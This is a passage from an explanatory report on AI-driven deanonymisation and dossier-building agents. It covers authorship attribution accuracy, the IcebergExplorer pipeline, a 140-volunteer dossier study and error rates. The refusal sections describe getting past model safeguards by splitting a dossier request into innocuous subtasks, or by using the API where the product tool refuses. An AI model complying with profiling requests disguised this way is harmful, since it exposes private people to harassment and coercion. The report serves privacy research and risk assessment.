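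On Reddit, success depended heavily on how much a person had posted. Fable 5.2 named the username for 13% of comments by people who had posted or commented 1 to 50 times in the same forum over a year, and for 69% of comments by people who had done so more than 500 times. The 69% figure is based on 165 comments, and every comment in the test had at least 200 words. Success also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 was right for 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers but only 13% in one for anthropology questions.

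Each of these comments had already appeared next to its author's username, which isn't a real name. The people at risk are those who post often from one account and also write elsewhere unsigned or under a second name. The researchers estimate that their experiments on human authors cost about $2,700, not counting several of the follow-up tests. That suggests each answer cost a few cents.

### Confidence and wrong names

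Fable 5.2 offered a name for all but 6.9% of the texts, and Opus 5.5 for all but 6.0%. Across all the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right on only 27%, so most of its names were wrong.

Fable 5.2's confidence levels make its answers much more useful to an attacker. It reported a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of these were correct. An attacker could ignore all the other answers and still keep about four fifths of the correct names. Among answers that met the same cut-off, 76% were correct for Opus 5.5, just over 50% for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reported high confidence but was usually wrong.

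Repeating the question is a weaker check of whether an answer is right. In five runs on 1,240 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those (77%) were right. When an answer changed between runs, it usually changed from one wrong name to another.

Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers on public texts named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. As with searches of a candidate pool, though, these wrong names could outnumber the right ones if the model could identify very few of the authors. The rate might be lower for obscure writers, since the model would have less basis for naming anyone confidently.

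### Familiarity

To test whether models identify familiar people more often, the researchers gave each model a name or username without any text, asked it to rate how familiar the name was from 0 to 3, and averaged two ratings. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of the reviews by people it rated 0.

These ratings predicted success better than more obvious measures. Ranking Reddit accounts by Opus 5.5's familiarity rating put an account it had identified above one it hadn't 89% of the time, compared with 78% when ranking by the amount posted. Ratings from one model also predicted another model's success, which makes sense if the companies train on many of the same web pages.

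Models probably learn to link prose to a name during training, when they repeatedly predict the next word of a text. Many texts include their author's name, and learning how a particular person writes, and about what, improves those predictions. A model that has never seen someone's writing has no such link. The companies do not publish their training data, so nobody outside can confirm this explanation directly. Fable 5.2's success correlated modestly (0.31) with how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in an open collection of web text. The correlations with the reviewer's number of papers (0.13) and citations (0.11) were weaker.

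Fiction shows the same pattern. Fable 5.2 identified 4% of the stories by authors with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, and half of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings. It identified all 34 texts by authors with more than 10,000.

More reasoning helps mainly with people the model knows slightly. The researchers tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table gives Fable 5.2's accuracy at each effort setting.

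| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 6.7% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The "a little familiar" group contains only 19 accounts, so its exact percentages are uncertain. The main experiment ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, and the model would probably have named more people at maximum effort.

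People who have published little are therefore fairly safe from this method for now. An agent that searches the web may still find them, because it needs only a staff page or a thesis. A model may also attribute their words to a better-known friend, as Piper saw. The group of people that models can recognise is also growing. Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit users from their comments as Opus 5.5, which was less than two months older, although Fable's higher effort setting may explain some of the difference.

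Ruth Calder often posts on a forum as tidewater and has published nothing under her own name. If a model had learned to recognise her forum posts, it might attribute an unsigned complaint about her employer to tidewater, but it would still not link tidewater to Ruth Calder.

### Style or subject

A model could identify a paper's author from the prose or from who is known to work on the problem. To compare the two, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers and asked for two people working on the topic. One of them was an author of the paper 12% of the time, and 53% of the time when Opus 5.5 was given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author 76% of the time. The subject alone can therefore be a strong clue if the description is specific enough.

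Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, also used only titles and abstracts, but gave five possible authors from the same field to choose from. An older open model chose correctly 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected by chance. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11% on the same kind of task, which is worse than guessing and makes the comparison with people hard to interpret.

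Knowing the topic helped much less with peer reviews. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself. But a review contains technical arguments and references as well as style, and some reviewers recommend their own papers. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

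The models' explanations are poor evidence of which clues they used. Piper found many of them absurd. ChatGPT's explanation for the application essay was that it was clearly by somebody who would grow up to explain complex policy. Iyyer's team had another model check the factual claims in the explanations given for ICML reviews, and it found support for 96% of the claims it could assess. But a true claim about a reviewer may have nothing to do with why the model named that person.

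Rewriting the texts separates style from subject more cleanly. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon disguise each author's style while keeping the content, then asked two models to name the author again. Each figure for the rewritten texts averages the results from two versions.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
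| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Public journal reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

On private reviews, both models lost more than half of their correct answers, so style probably mattered a great deal there. On papers, Opus 5.5 lost only about a tenth, presumably because the research problem and citations were still in the text.

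### Rewriting, refusing and deleting

Rewriting a text gives the least protection to the people who are easiest to recognise. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model named the writer of 32 before rewriting and 27.5 on average afterwards. The researchers did not test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts, but it would probably have named more. They also tested only machine rewriting, so the results don't show how well people can hide by changing their own style.

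Models can also refuse to answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments. Through the API, which connects other software to the model, it left only 14 unanswered. Among the refusals examined more closely, the most common stated reason was the harm of naming the wrong person. The difference between Claude Code and the API suggests that developers could make such refusals more common, but for now an attacker can simply use the API.

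Deleting old posts doesn't remove what models have already learned from them. What they learned can also help someone forge a person's writing. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and had it write two comments in that user's style. Opus 5.5 then attributed at least one of the imitations to the real user for 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts that it had learned well and had identified from real comments. Nobody tested whether the imitations would fool human readers, but anyone who treated the model's answer as proof of authorship could blame a person for something they never wrote.

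## Full dossiers from a name, May to December 2026

Naming an account's owner or a text's author gives an investigator only a starting point. Someone who wants to put pressure on an official or a witness usually has the name already and needs more information about the person. The agent that Heiding and colleagues tested in 2024 also started from a name, but it stopped after a few web pages and looked only for interests to mention in an email. In 2026 researchers built agents that keep searching until they have a full dossier, and compared the results with what people could find.

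### Three tiers of exposure

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, consider an attacker who knows only the target's full name and affiliation, such as a university or employer. They sort what the attacker can learn into three tiers. Directly identifiable information is what a page states outright and a search engine can find, such as an email address or a link to a staff page. Contextually inferred information comes from attribute inference on a single document, and aggregated mosaic information comes from combining several sources.

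Their example of the mosaic tier is a student who posts a screenshot of an email from a security conference accepting their first paper, with the personal details masked. Another of the student's posts praises the food near campus, and the site shows the region the student is posting from. If the city there has only one university, the attacker knows the affiliation. The conference publishes its accepted papers with the authors in order, so the attacker looks for a first author from that university. A large university might have several, which would leave the attacker with a shortlist.

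The researchers asked 60 people how invasive they would find each tier. They rated aggregated information as more invasive than information inferred from one document. But they disagreed about whether looking up public information invades privacy, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". People seem to object to the finished dossier more consistently than to the searches that produce it.

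Much of the information in these dossiers comes from people other than the subject. *Profiling for Pennies* describes a student's post on a Chinese social network. The student's university had published articles about competition winners that gave each winner's year, course, class and photograph. The student had objected, without success, and later found that searching for a name and a region was enough to bring up the articles. The post drew more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments, and helplessness was the most prominent feeling in the comments.

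### How IcebergExplorer searches

Chen and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer to measure this exposure. Suppose an attacker gives it Ruth Calder's name and the bus company she works for. A model writes search queries, and a search engine returns links with short extracts. The model scores each extract for how clearly it concerns the target, how much it adds and how likely the page is to lead to more. An extract about a Ruth Calder who sells houses in Arizona would score low on the first criterion, so the agent would probably not open the page.

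The agent downloads the pages that pass and keeps only the passages about the target, along with any pictures and links. A stricter check then rejects pages whose connection to the target is doubtful. A vision model transcribes any writing in the pictures and looks for clues to the place and people shown.

Next, the agent compares the new evidence with the dossier and can add, update or delete facts. If an old wedding announcement had led it to list Ruth Calder as married, last spring's obituary would make it change that to widowed. Finally, the model looks for conclusions that follow from the combined facts, notes what is still missing and suggests where to search next, and the cycle starts again.

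The original name and employer stay in the agent's context throughout, so it is less likely to start researching somebody else. This can still happen, because the agent uses what it has found to choose its next searches. If it mistakenly accepted a fact about the Arizona Ruth Calder, it might search for more about her.

### Ninety-six facts and fifteen

Chen and colleagues first tested the agent on 30 scholars who agreed by email to take part. The scholars were chosen at random from people with a first-author paper at a recent computer science conference. Two annotators checked every fact and web address by hand. For comparison, three computer science doctoral students did the same task. Chen and colleagues call them "human experts", but they were not professional investigators.

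| | Facts per person | Facts correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Qwen3 | 19 | 78% | 2 minutes |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

With Gemini, the agent therefore produced about 89 true facts and 7 false ones per person, while the students produced 15 true ones and no false ones. GPT-4.1 found slightly more than Gemini but got about 21 facts wrong per person. Its errors were concentrated in certain kinds of fact. Across the study's 17 categories, it got only 21% of facts right in one, about half in two others, and more than 90% in several more. Average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular fact in a dossier is true.

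The gap between 96 facts and 15 exaggerates the agent's advantage in finding information, because the agent mostly just recorded more from each page. The students used slightly more web pages per person than the Gemini version did, about 15 compared with 13, but they recorded about one fact per page and the agent recorded seven. An academic's home page may list ten awards, and a person in a hurry might note only the most important. The agent did find more pictures, with a genuine photograph of the right person in 83% of cases, compared with 40% for the students.

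The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 90% "within 10 minutes at a cost under $3". The time matches the GPT-4o runs, which averaged 315 seconds, but the cost is for the Gemini runs, which took 1,257 seconds, longer than the students needed. The extra time may not matter to an attacker, since nobody has to watch the agent work.

As in earlier experiments, scholars are also unusually easy to research. Much of what the agent found concerned achievements and online accounts, and university and academic sites were among its main sources. Such facts help confirm that the agent has the right person but give an attacker little to threaten anyone with.

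In a second test, 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations checked their own results. With GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Oddly, the same model scored 13 percentage points lower on the scholars, who should have been easier. This may be because people can recognise a true statement about themselves that an outside annotator couldn't confirm. They may also be more willing to accept a fact that is nearly right. Three quarters of the volunteers discovered information that somebody had published without their consent.

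For one volunteer, the agent followed a link from a personal home page to a social media account about hobbies. Its weekday posts came from cafés near the volunteer's office and its weekend posts from another city, with reviews of expensive restaurants in both. The agent concluded from these posts that the volunteer travelled home to family every weekend. It also worked out where the family home was and estimated disposable income from how often the volunteer ate out and at what price. The volunteer confirmed the conclusions and was shocked, because no single post contained them. A thief could use this information even if none of it is embarrassing.

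The researchers also tested whether the dossiers made messages more appealing, a comparison the 2024 phishing experiment lacked. GPT-4.1 wrote job suggestions, product suggestions and titles for social media posts for each volunteer, some with the dossier and some without. The volunteers chose the ones they found more attractive, relevant or persuasive, without knowing which were which. They preferred the versions written from the dossier 87 to 90% of the time over versions written with no knowledge of the person, and 70 to 80% of the time over versions that drew on an ordinary model's web search and reasoning. Detailed research therefore seems to help tailor an offer, but the volunteers had nothing to lose by their choice, and choosing a title in a study is very different from giving in to a threat.

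### Refusals

The companies that sell these models could make dossiers harder to compile by training the models to refuse. *Profiling for Pennies* measured how often the models refused. The table gives the share of requests each model refused when it answered from memory, when it could search the web, when it worked in its maker's "deep research" mode for long reports, and when it ran inside IcebergExplorer. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not report.

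| Model | From memory | With web search | Deep research | In IcebergExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | – | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | – | 3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The models refused most often when they had no web access, and so had almost no information about these scholars to reveal. DeepSeek V3 never refused, but without web access it made about three statements per person, all of them false. None of the models refused once they could search the web.

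Gemini's refusal rate varies the most. In deep research mode it refused all 30 requests, but inside IcebergExplorer it refused only one. This is probably because the agent's prompts are for small tasks that resemble ordinary office work, such as scoring an extract or merging two records, and never for a dossier. Li got past the safeguards in the interview study in the same way. GPT-4o is an exception. It refused 30% of the time inside the agent but never with web search alone. Its average of 70 facts appears to leave out the people it refused to profile. Counting them as zero would lower the average to about 50.

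Ordinary chatbots often gave useless results even when they agreed to help. With web search and extended reasoning, Gemini produced 17 facts per person, of which 4% were correct. The same model got 93% right in IcebergExplorer, so IcebergExplorer's repeated searching and checking probably mattered far more than the choice of model, although different search tools may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o was the best of the chatbots, with nine facts per person at 92% accuracy, which was enough for a short introduction to someone but much less than a dossier.

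In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small study of members of their own team. Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research often refused direct requests to compile a profile. The team's own system started from only a name and compiled a detailed profile with a source for each claim. The study provides little evidence of how exposed a stranger would be, because it reports these findings without counts, and the team excluded sensitive inferences and used only the subjects' own public pages.

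A system that collects widely will find the same university under its full name and its initials, the same job on five sites, and an employer the person left years ago. Lin and colleagues' system stores people, organisations and publications as points in a network, with links for relationships such as "works at" or "wrote". It then merges points that stand for the same thing, removes repeated links and chooses between conflicting claims. It usually keeps the claim that has more sources and fits better with the rest of the network, and a model resolves the hard cases. The researchers found that this cleaning reduced contradictions in the finished profile. Counting sources can still mislead, because websites copy one another and an outdated job title may appear on more pages than the current one.

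### Dossiers on 140 volunteers

On December 1, 2026, Paleka and colleagues published a study of much longer investigations, covering more people. Their agent also begins with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, written for the Russian news site SecurityLab, that the agent searches social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, and tests its own hypotheses with almost no help from an operator.

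The agent had no access to closed government or company systems, but the commercial databases include services that search data from past leaks. Anyone can pay to use these services, so they count as open sources. People whose passwords or phone numbers leaked never chose to make them public, and they can't reduce this part of their exposure by posting less.

The researchers compiled dossiers on about 140 volunteers who had agreed in advance. The average dossier cost about $100 and contained 12 photographs and about 12,800 words, or roughly forty pages. Of the volunteers, 89 read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire.

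| What the 89 volunteers reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Average rating for accuracy | 8.2 out of 10 |
| Found at least one fact they thought extremely hard to discover | about 80% |
| Median number of findings that surprised them | 11 |
| Rated the potential harm as high | 27% |
| Median estimate of the human work required | 30 hours |
| Doubted that a specialist could compile such a dossier at all | 12% |
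| Found at least one error | 97% |

The study's professional investigators charged $72 an hour on average, so 30 hours of their work would cost about $2,200, or 22 times as much as the agent. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, makes the same conversion. But the 30 hours are the volunteers' own guess, and most people have never investigated anyone. Someone surprised by a finding may assume it took days to uncover, when an experienced investigator would know where to look. The researchers' direct comparison with professionals is better evidence on cost.

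The harm figure matters most for pressure campaigns, because a dossier is useful for them only if it contains something the target would not want known or used. If 27% of the 89 volunteers saw a high potential for harm, that is about 24 people. The figure could be too low for the general population, because people with a serious secret might not volunteer for such a study. It could also be too high, because about 50 volunteers did not complete the questionnaire, and those with dull dossiers may have had less reason to finish reading them. Among the volunteers, 42% said AI assistants should usually refuse requests to profile a person, and 14% said they should usually help.

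The agent also connected volunteers to anonymous accounts. The lack of a list of bus dispatchers protected Ruth Calder in the earlier tests, but an agent that starts with her name does not have to pick her out from a whole city. It could find the newspaper's photograph from the county fair, because the caption names her. The photograph would show that she makes quilts and what one of them looks like, and the agent could then search quilting forums for the same quilt.

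### An affair and a hidden relative

One dossier dated a volunteer's current relationship back to possibly 2017 and an earlier one to 2017–2019. Together, these otherwise unremarkable dates suggested an affair, and the volunteer wrote that the finding "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". The agent could find this without anyone having published it, because the volunteer had left traces of the two relationships in places that no one had thought to compare.

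The same evidence could have had an innocent explanation. A couple may count their years together from the day they met, or an old profile may still show a relationship that ended long before. The agent had written only that the current relationship "may" go back that far. The volunteer confirmed the conclusion, but the target of a real investigation would be unlikely to do so.

In another dossier, the agent identified a volunteer as a child of a senior military officer. She had not expected this, because "neither of us ever wrote this publicly". A family connection that people never mention can still be found if somebody else has recorded it. Antipov reports that some unexpected findings came from information that relatives and acquaintances had left online. The obituary that names Ruth Calder as a surviving spouse could also list her children, her siblings and the towns they live in.

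For one volunteer, the agent worked out a home address from the domain name of a family's email, which abbreviated the street and house number. Such an abbreviation could fit thousands of addresses across a country, but few in a single village. The volunteer believed that the address was not recorded anywhere online and that the agent must have deduced it. The agent also inferred time zones from the records that programming tools keep of each change to software. Changes in time zone across these records can show when a programmer was travelling.

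Other dossiers mentioned a father who had disappeared years earlier and a relative in a psychiatric institution. These details are different from the research interests that Heiding and colleagues' agent collected. Someone could use a family tragedy to frighten or manipulate a person even if that person had done nothing wrong. The dossiers also exposed former partners and relatives, for whom the volunteers could not consent.

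### Three professional investigators

Paleka and colleagues hired three private investigators to compare the agent with professionals. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering topics such as family, relationships and where the person lived. The agent worked alone, while the investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services.

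| | Average cost per person investigated | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the investigators at about one eighteenth of the cost. With the larger budget, a quarter of what the investigators cost, it answered roughly 69 of the 88 questions, compared with their 48. It answered 15 questions that none of the investigators did. If those 15 are among the 69, at least one investigator also answered each of the other 54, so professionals could also find most of what the agent found.

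The rules put the investigators at a disadvantage by barring them from interviewing witnesses, visiting places or using certain offline sources. In an ordinary case, a five-minute phone call to a neighbour might establish where somebody lives. The ban on visits didn't affect the agent, which can't knock on doors anyway. The investigators also had only about four hours per person, while a client with a serious reason to investigate someone might pay for several days. The contest shows that the agent is cheaper for desk work, but not that it would beat a professional who could work normally.

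Seven people are also a small sample. Questions about the same person are related, because several answers can depend on finding the same family tree. One or two unusually private volunteers could therefore have changed the scores a good deal. This hardly affects the conclusion about cost, because the difference between $16 and $284 is so large, but the 23-point lead at the larger budget is less certain.

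A score of 78% is also closer to recall than to precision. It is the share of questions the agent answered correctly, and it doesn't show whether the agent answered the other 22% wrongly or not at all. That difference matters a great deal to someone who plans to act on the answers.

At $100 each, full dossiers on 10,000 people would cost a million dollars, which a government or a large company could afford. A lone harasser could not, but usually has only one target, and $100 is within reach of a former partner, a rival for a job or a neighbour with a grievance. Such people could not download this agent, because the researchers have withheld the details of how it works. They would have to build one or wait for somebody to sell one.

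### Errors in nearly every dossier

Almost 97% of the volunteers who rated their dossiers found at least one error. The researchers also checked the dossiers of 20 volunteers claim by claim. About 3% of the claims were false, and nobody could say with confidence whether another 2% or so were true.

The two percentages are consistent. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false and errors are independent, the chance that a dossier with *n* claims contains no error is 0.97^*n*. For 115 claims, that is 3%, so 97% of such dossiers would contain at least one error. A document of 12,800 words can easily contain more than 115 claims. Real errors tend to come in groups, since one mistaken identity can produce several false statements, and readers also miss some. Even so, a dossier this long will nearly always contain something false unless the error rate is far below 3%.

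Some of the mistakes were harmless, such as when the agent mistook a family's cat, which had its own Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister. But in another dossier, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said such an accusation could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. If that share applies to the 3% of claims that were false, about one claim in 250 is false and could cause serious harm, so a long dossier could be expected to contain about one.

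The accurate parts of a dossier make these errors more dangerous, because a reader who checks ten statements and finds them all correct will be inclined to believe the rest. With an error rate of 3%, ten statements chosen at random would all be correct about 74% of the time, so this check would usually find no errors.

An attacker faces the same difficulty. Conclusions that depend on several facts are often the most useful for putting pressure on someone, but they are less reliable than the individual facts. If a supposed affair rests on three claims, each with a 97% chance of being true, there is only a 91% chance that all three are true, and even then they may have an innocent explanation. The attacker can check the evidence for the one finding they intend to use, which takes far less work than compiling the dossier. Someone deciding whether to hire Ruth Calder or rent her a flat has less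 reason to check.

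## Errors about people, and people not yet tested

About 3% of the claims in the December 2026 dossiers were false. The subjects of that study were volunteers, and the agent started with enough detail to distinguish each from other people with the same name. A real investigator may know only a common name, and the target may have left few public traces or write mostly in places an agent can't search. The error rate for such people could be much higher.

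### Two people with one name

Suppose an agent researching Ruth Calder finds a bankruptcy notice for a different Ruth Calder in Superior, Wisconsin, just across the harbour from Duluth. The names match and the towns are neighbours, so the agent adds the bankruptcy to the file. Its next searches include the word "bankruptcy" and bring up the other woman's failed shop, her business partner and her divorce. These pages agree because they are all about the other woman, but the agent may take their agreement as confirmation that the bankruptcy belongs to its subject. The finished dossier could list the other woman's debts alongside the right Ruth Calder's address.

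*SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of why search agents fail, describes a similar mistake. An agent had to identify a person from several clues. Within its first few steps, it settled on a candidate because of a search snippet from a low-quality page. Most of its later searches were about that candidate, and it never properly checked whether the person fitted the remaining clues.

Contradictory evidence doesn't always correct such a mistake. Wen and Li replaced true details in their invented interviews with false ones, and several reasoning models identified the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. The models' candidates were right in this case, but an agent that dismisses contradictions this way could also keep a wrong candidate.

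An error does the most damage when it comes early. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compiles career dossiers on medical researchers for their university. The agent first finds the person's profile pages, then imports the publications of the matching author from research databases. A wrong match at the start would bring in another researcher's entire list of papers. Two members of staff checked 507 findings about ten researchers, and 93 were rejected by at least one of them, mostly for weak sources or exaggerated achievements. None of the causes they recorded was mistaken identity, probably because the university had supplied each person's name, institution and grant records.

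Several studies have measured how well models tell similar people apart when the records are less helpful:

- *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether pairs of records from the Mongol world described the same historical person. All 13 of its errors merged two different people. It had judged ten of those pairs correctly when the names were hidden, so seeing the names made it worse.
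- *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) gave two Claude models 372 pairs of researchers who shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. The models agreed on only 42% of the pairs, and for most of those both were unsure. They were jointly confident that seven pairs were the same person, and one of the seven was wrong. It consisted of two Koreans with different given names whose co-authors overlapped.
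- In Wen and Li's tests, 90% of the names that models gave confidently for professors were right, compared with 48% for actors. A professor's job and publications together usually fit one person, whereas a film's credits fit its whole cast.

An agent can also inherit errors from the databases it consults. Many Chinese names written with different characters are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) cites an apparent author named Wang, credited with 11 papers a day, who was really hundreds of people. The opposite error, splitting one person's work across several records, would leave gaps in a dossier.

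None of these figures measures how often an agent that starts with a random person's name profiles a namesake. The closest figure is from the 2024 phishing experiment, where the agent profiled the wrong person in two of 51 cases, but the participants had supplied their affiliation and field of work.

### Invented biographies

A model can also make false claims about a person without confusing them with someone else. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. Ireland's regulator has since taken the lead,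 and noyb still lists the case as pending.

By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT searched the web when someone asked about a person, which had stopped it from falsely calling Holmen a murderer. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that when the technology site repeated the question, ChatGPT now mentioned business owners named Arve Holmen, with a caveat that they might not be the same person.

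Searching does not reliably prevent false statements. In the IcebergExplorer study, Chen and colleagues also asked ordinary chatbots and research tools about their 30 scholars. The table shows how many statements each system made per scholar and how many of them human annotators confirmed.

| System | Statements per scholar | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, deep research | 18 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, web search and reasoning | 11 | 5% |
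| Qwen3 Coder, deep research | 10 | 27% |
| Perplexity, web search | 11 | 53% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, deep research | 7 | 57% |
| GPT-4o, web search | 8 | 71% |
| GPT-4o, web search and reasoning | 9 | 92% |

The study doesn't separate invented facts from true facts about other people. But only about 1% of the web addresses Meta AI gave led to a working page about the right person, so its sources could not have supported most of its answers.

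These are older models, but newer ones still make mistakes about people when they rely on memory. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked four models 2,925 questions, each with two scientists as the possible answers, and turned off their search tools. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Random guessing would give 50%. More reasoning cut DeepSeek's errors to 11% and Claude's from 24% to 6%, but hardly helped GPT and made Gemini slightly worse. When the models had profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings produced no errors and the highest error rate was 3.4%, so the models could compare two people well even though they did not reliably remember the facts about them.

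Invention is therefore one of the easier errors to reduce, since the agent can be required to find a source for every claim. When Arvan and colleagues required this, the closest their agent came to making something up was a broken or mismatched link in four of its 507 findings. Requiring sources does less to prevent confusion between people with the same name, because a source can still be about the wrong person.

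### People who are unusual for their group

Guesses based on what is typical, like those GPT-4 made from census records, can be accurate on average and still be wrong about unusual people. Suppose 90 out of 100 school bus dispatchers have a middle income and the other ten are rich or poor. A model that always guesses "middle income" is right 90% of the time but wrong about all ten of the others. The 2023 Reddit study and SynthPAI reported accuracy by attribute and by difficulty, which doesn't show whether the models did worse on unusual people.

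First names can lead to the same kind of guess. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), a study of how models process first names, warns that a name does not determine a person's race, gender, culture or traits.

*mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested what an agent would say about the views of four well-known AI researchers. Twenty of the questions were about obscure statements, each taken from a single source. Without any file on the person, the agent often declined to answer but never named a wrong position. When it had a profile that another model had written from memory, it named a wrong position on three or four of the 20, depending on who graded the answers. For example, when asked what Kaiming He considers the most important discovery of deep learning, it named residual connections, the technique he is best known for. He had actually said the most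 important discovery was that what a network learns on one task carries over to others.

The agent made no such errors when its profile came from the researchers' published work. The test was small, but all four graders found the same pattern. This suggests that a profile based on someone's reputation can be worse than no profile, because the agent stops indicating when it lacks information.

This matters for reconnaissance because people's fears, and the things they would make sacrifices to protect, are often not typical of their group. An attacker could guess that a dispatcher worries about losing her job. But if the dispatcher, Ruth Calder, is about to retire, the guess is useless, and the dossier wouldn't show that it was a guess.

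### Who took part in the experiments

Most of the people in these experiments were easier to research than the average person. Lermen and colleagues concede this about their Hacker News users. Wen and Li based their interviews on 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public questions and linked to pages about themselves. More than 40% of them were journalists, filmmakers or heads of companies. Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the whole population.

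Chen and colleagues chose scholars with rich public records to see how much an agent could find in the worst case. Their second group, the volunteers with varied occupations, allows a rough comparison. The same model found about two thirds as many facts per volunteer as per scholar, and it found a genuine photograph of 60% of the volunteers and 77% of the scholars. The volunteers had chosen to take part, though, and someone with almost no online presence might have seen little point in volunteering.

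We have less evidence about people with little public information about them. Kassis found that Claude Sonnet 5, relying on memory, declined to identify three less famous researchers in 30 to 90% of attempts, compared with 0 to 10% for four well-known researchers. Even the less famous three had long lists of publications. Someone who appears online only in a sister's wedding photographs would be a much harder test.

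Language is another gap in the testing. The largest tests used Hacker News, Reddit and LinkedIn, where most of the writing is in English. The studies of Chinese and Korean names show that matching records can be difficult, but they didn't test how complete or accurate a dossier would be on someone who writes only in, for instance, Amharic.

Some sites also block automated visitors, so Arvan and colleagues' agent could not read LinkedIn or Google Scholar. It found 82% of the researchers' known profile pages, the same as a person searching without AI. For a different group of researchers, it found 76%, while a person who used an AI chatbot found 85%, mostly because the person could open Google Scholar. Neither an agent nor a person outside the group can read a private group chat unless a member shares its contents.

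The least tested people are those who deliberately keep their accounts separate, and they may be the ones an attacker most wants to identify.

### Anonymised court rulings

Courts remove identifying details on purpose, so their rulings are a harder test than ordinary posts. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) ran several models on 7,673 rulings that Switzerland's highest court had published without the parties' names. The court checked the guesses, since only it knew the answers. The models identified one person. The researchers ran GPT-4, the strongest model, only on the 50 rulings where other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it declined to name anyone.

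The researchers had also identified the people in seven rulings themselves, using newspaper reports. No model could name these people from the ruling alone. The researchers collected about 100 related articles for each ruling and mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones. A search program then gave GPT-4 the five most relevant passages for each ruling. With these passages, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people but gave a full name for only one. The main obstacle was finding the right articles, and the researchers had done much of that work by hand.

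*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited this study as evidence that the risk was low for well-anonymised Swiss cases. That conclusion is now doubtful, because today's agents can do the searching themselves. They have identified people from redacted interviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents identified 79% of the people in a version of the Netflix test that gave very few clues, compared with 56% for an older matching method. Neither result shows how many court rulings an agent could now link to a name. Rulings that newspapers covered in detail are probably the most exposed.

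### Which limits will last

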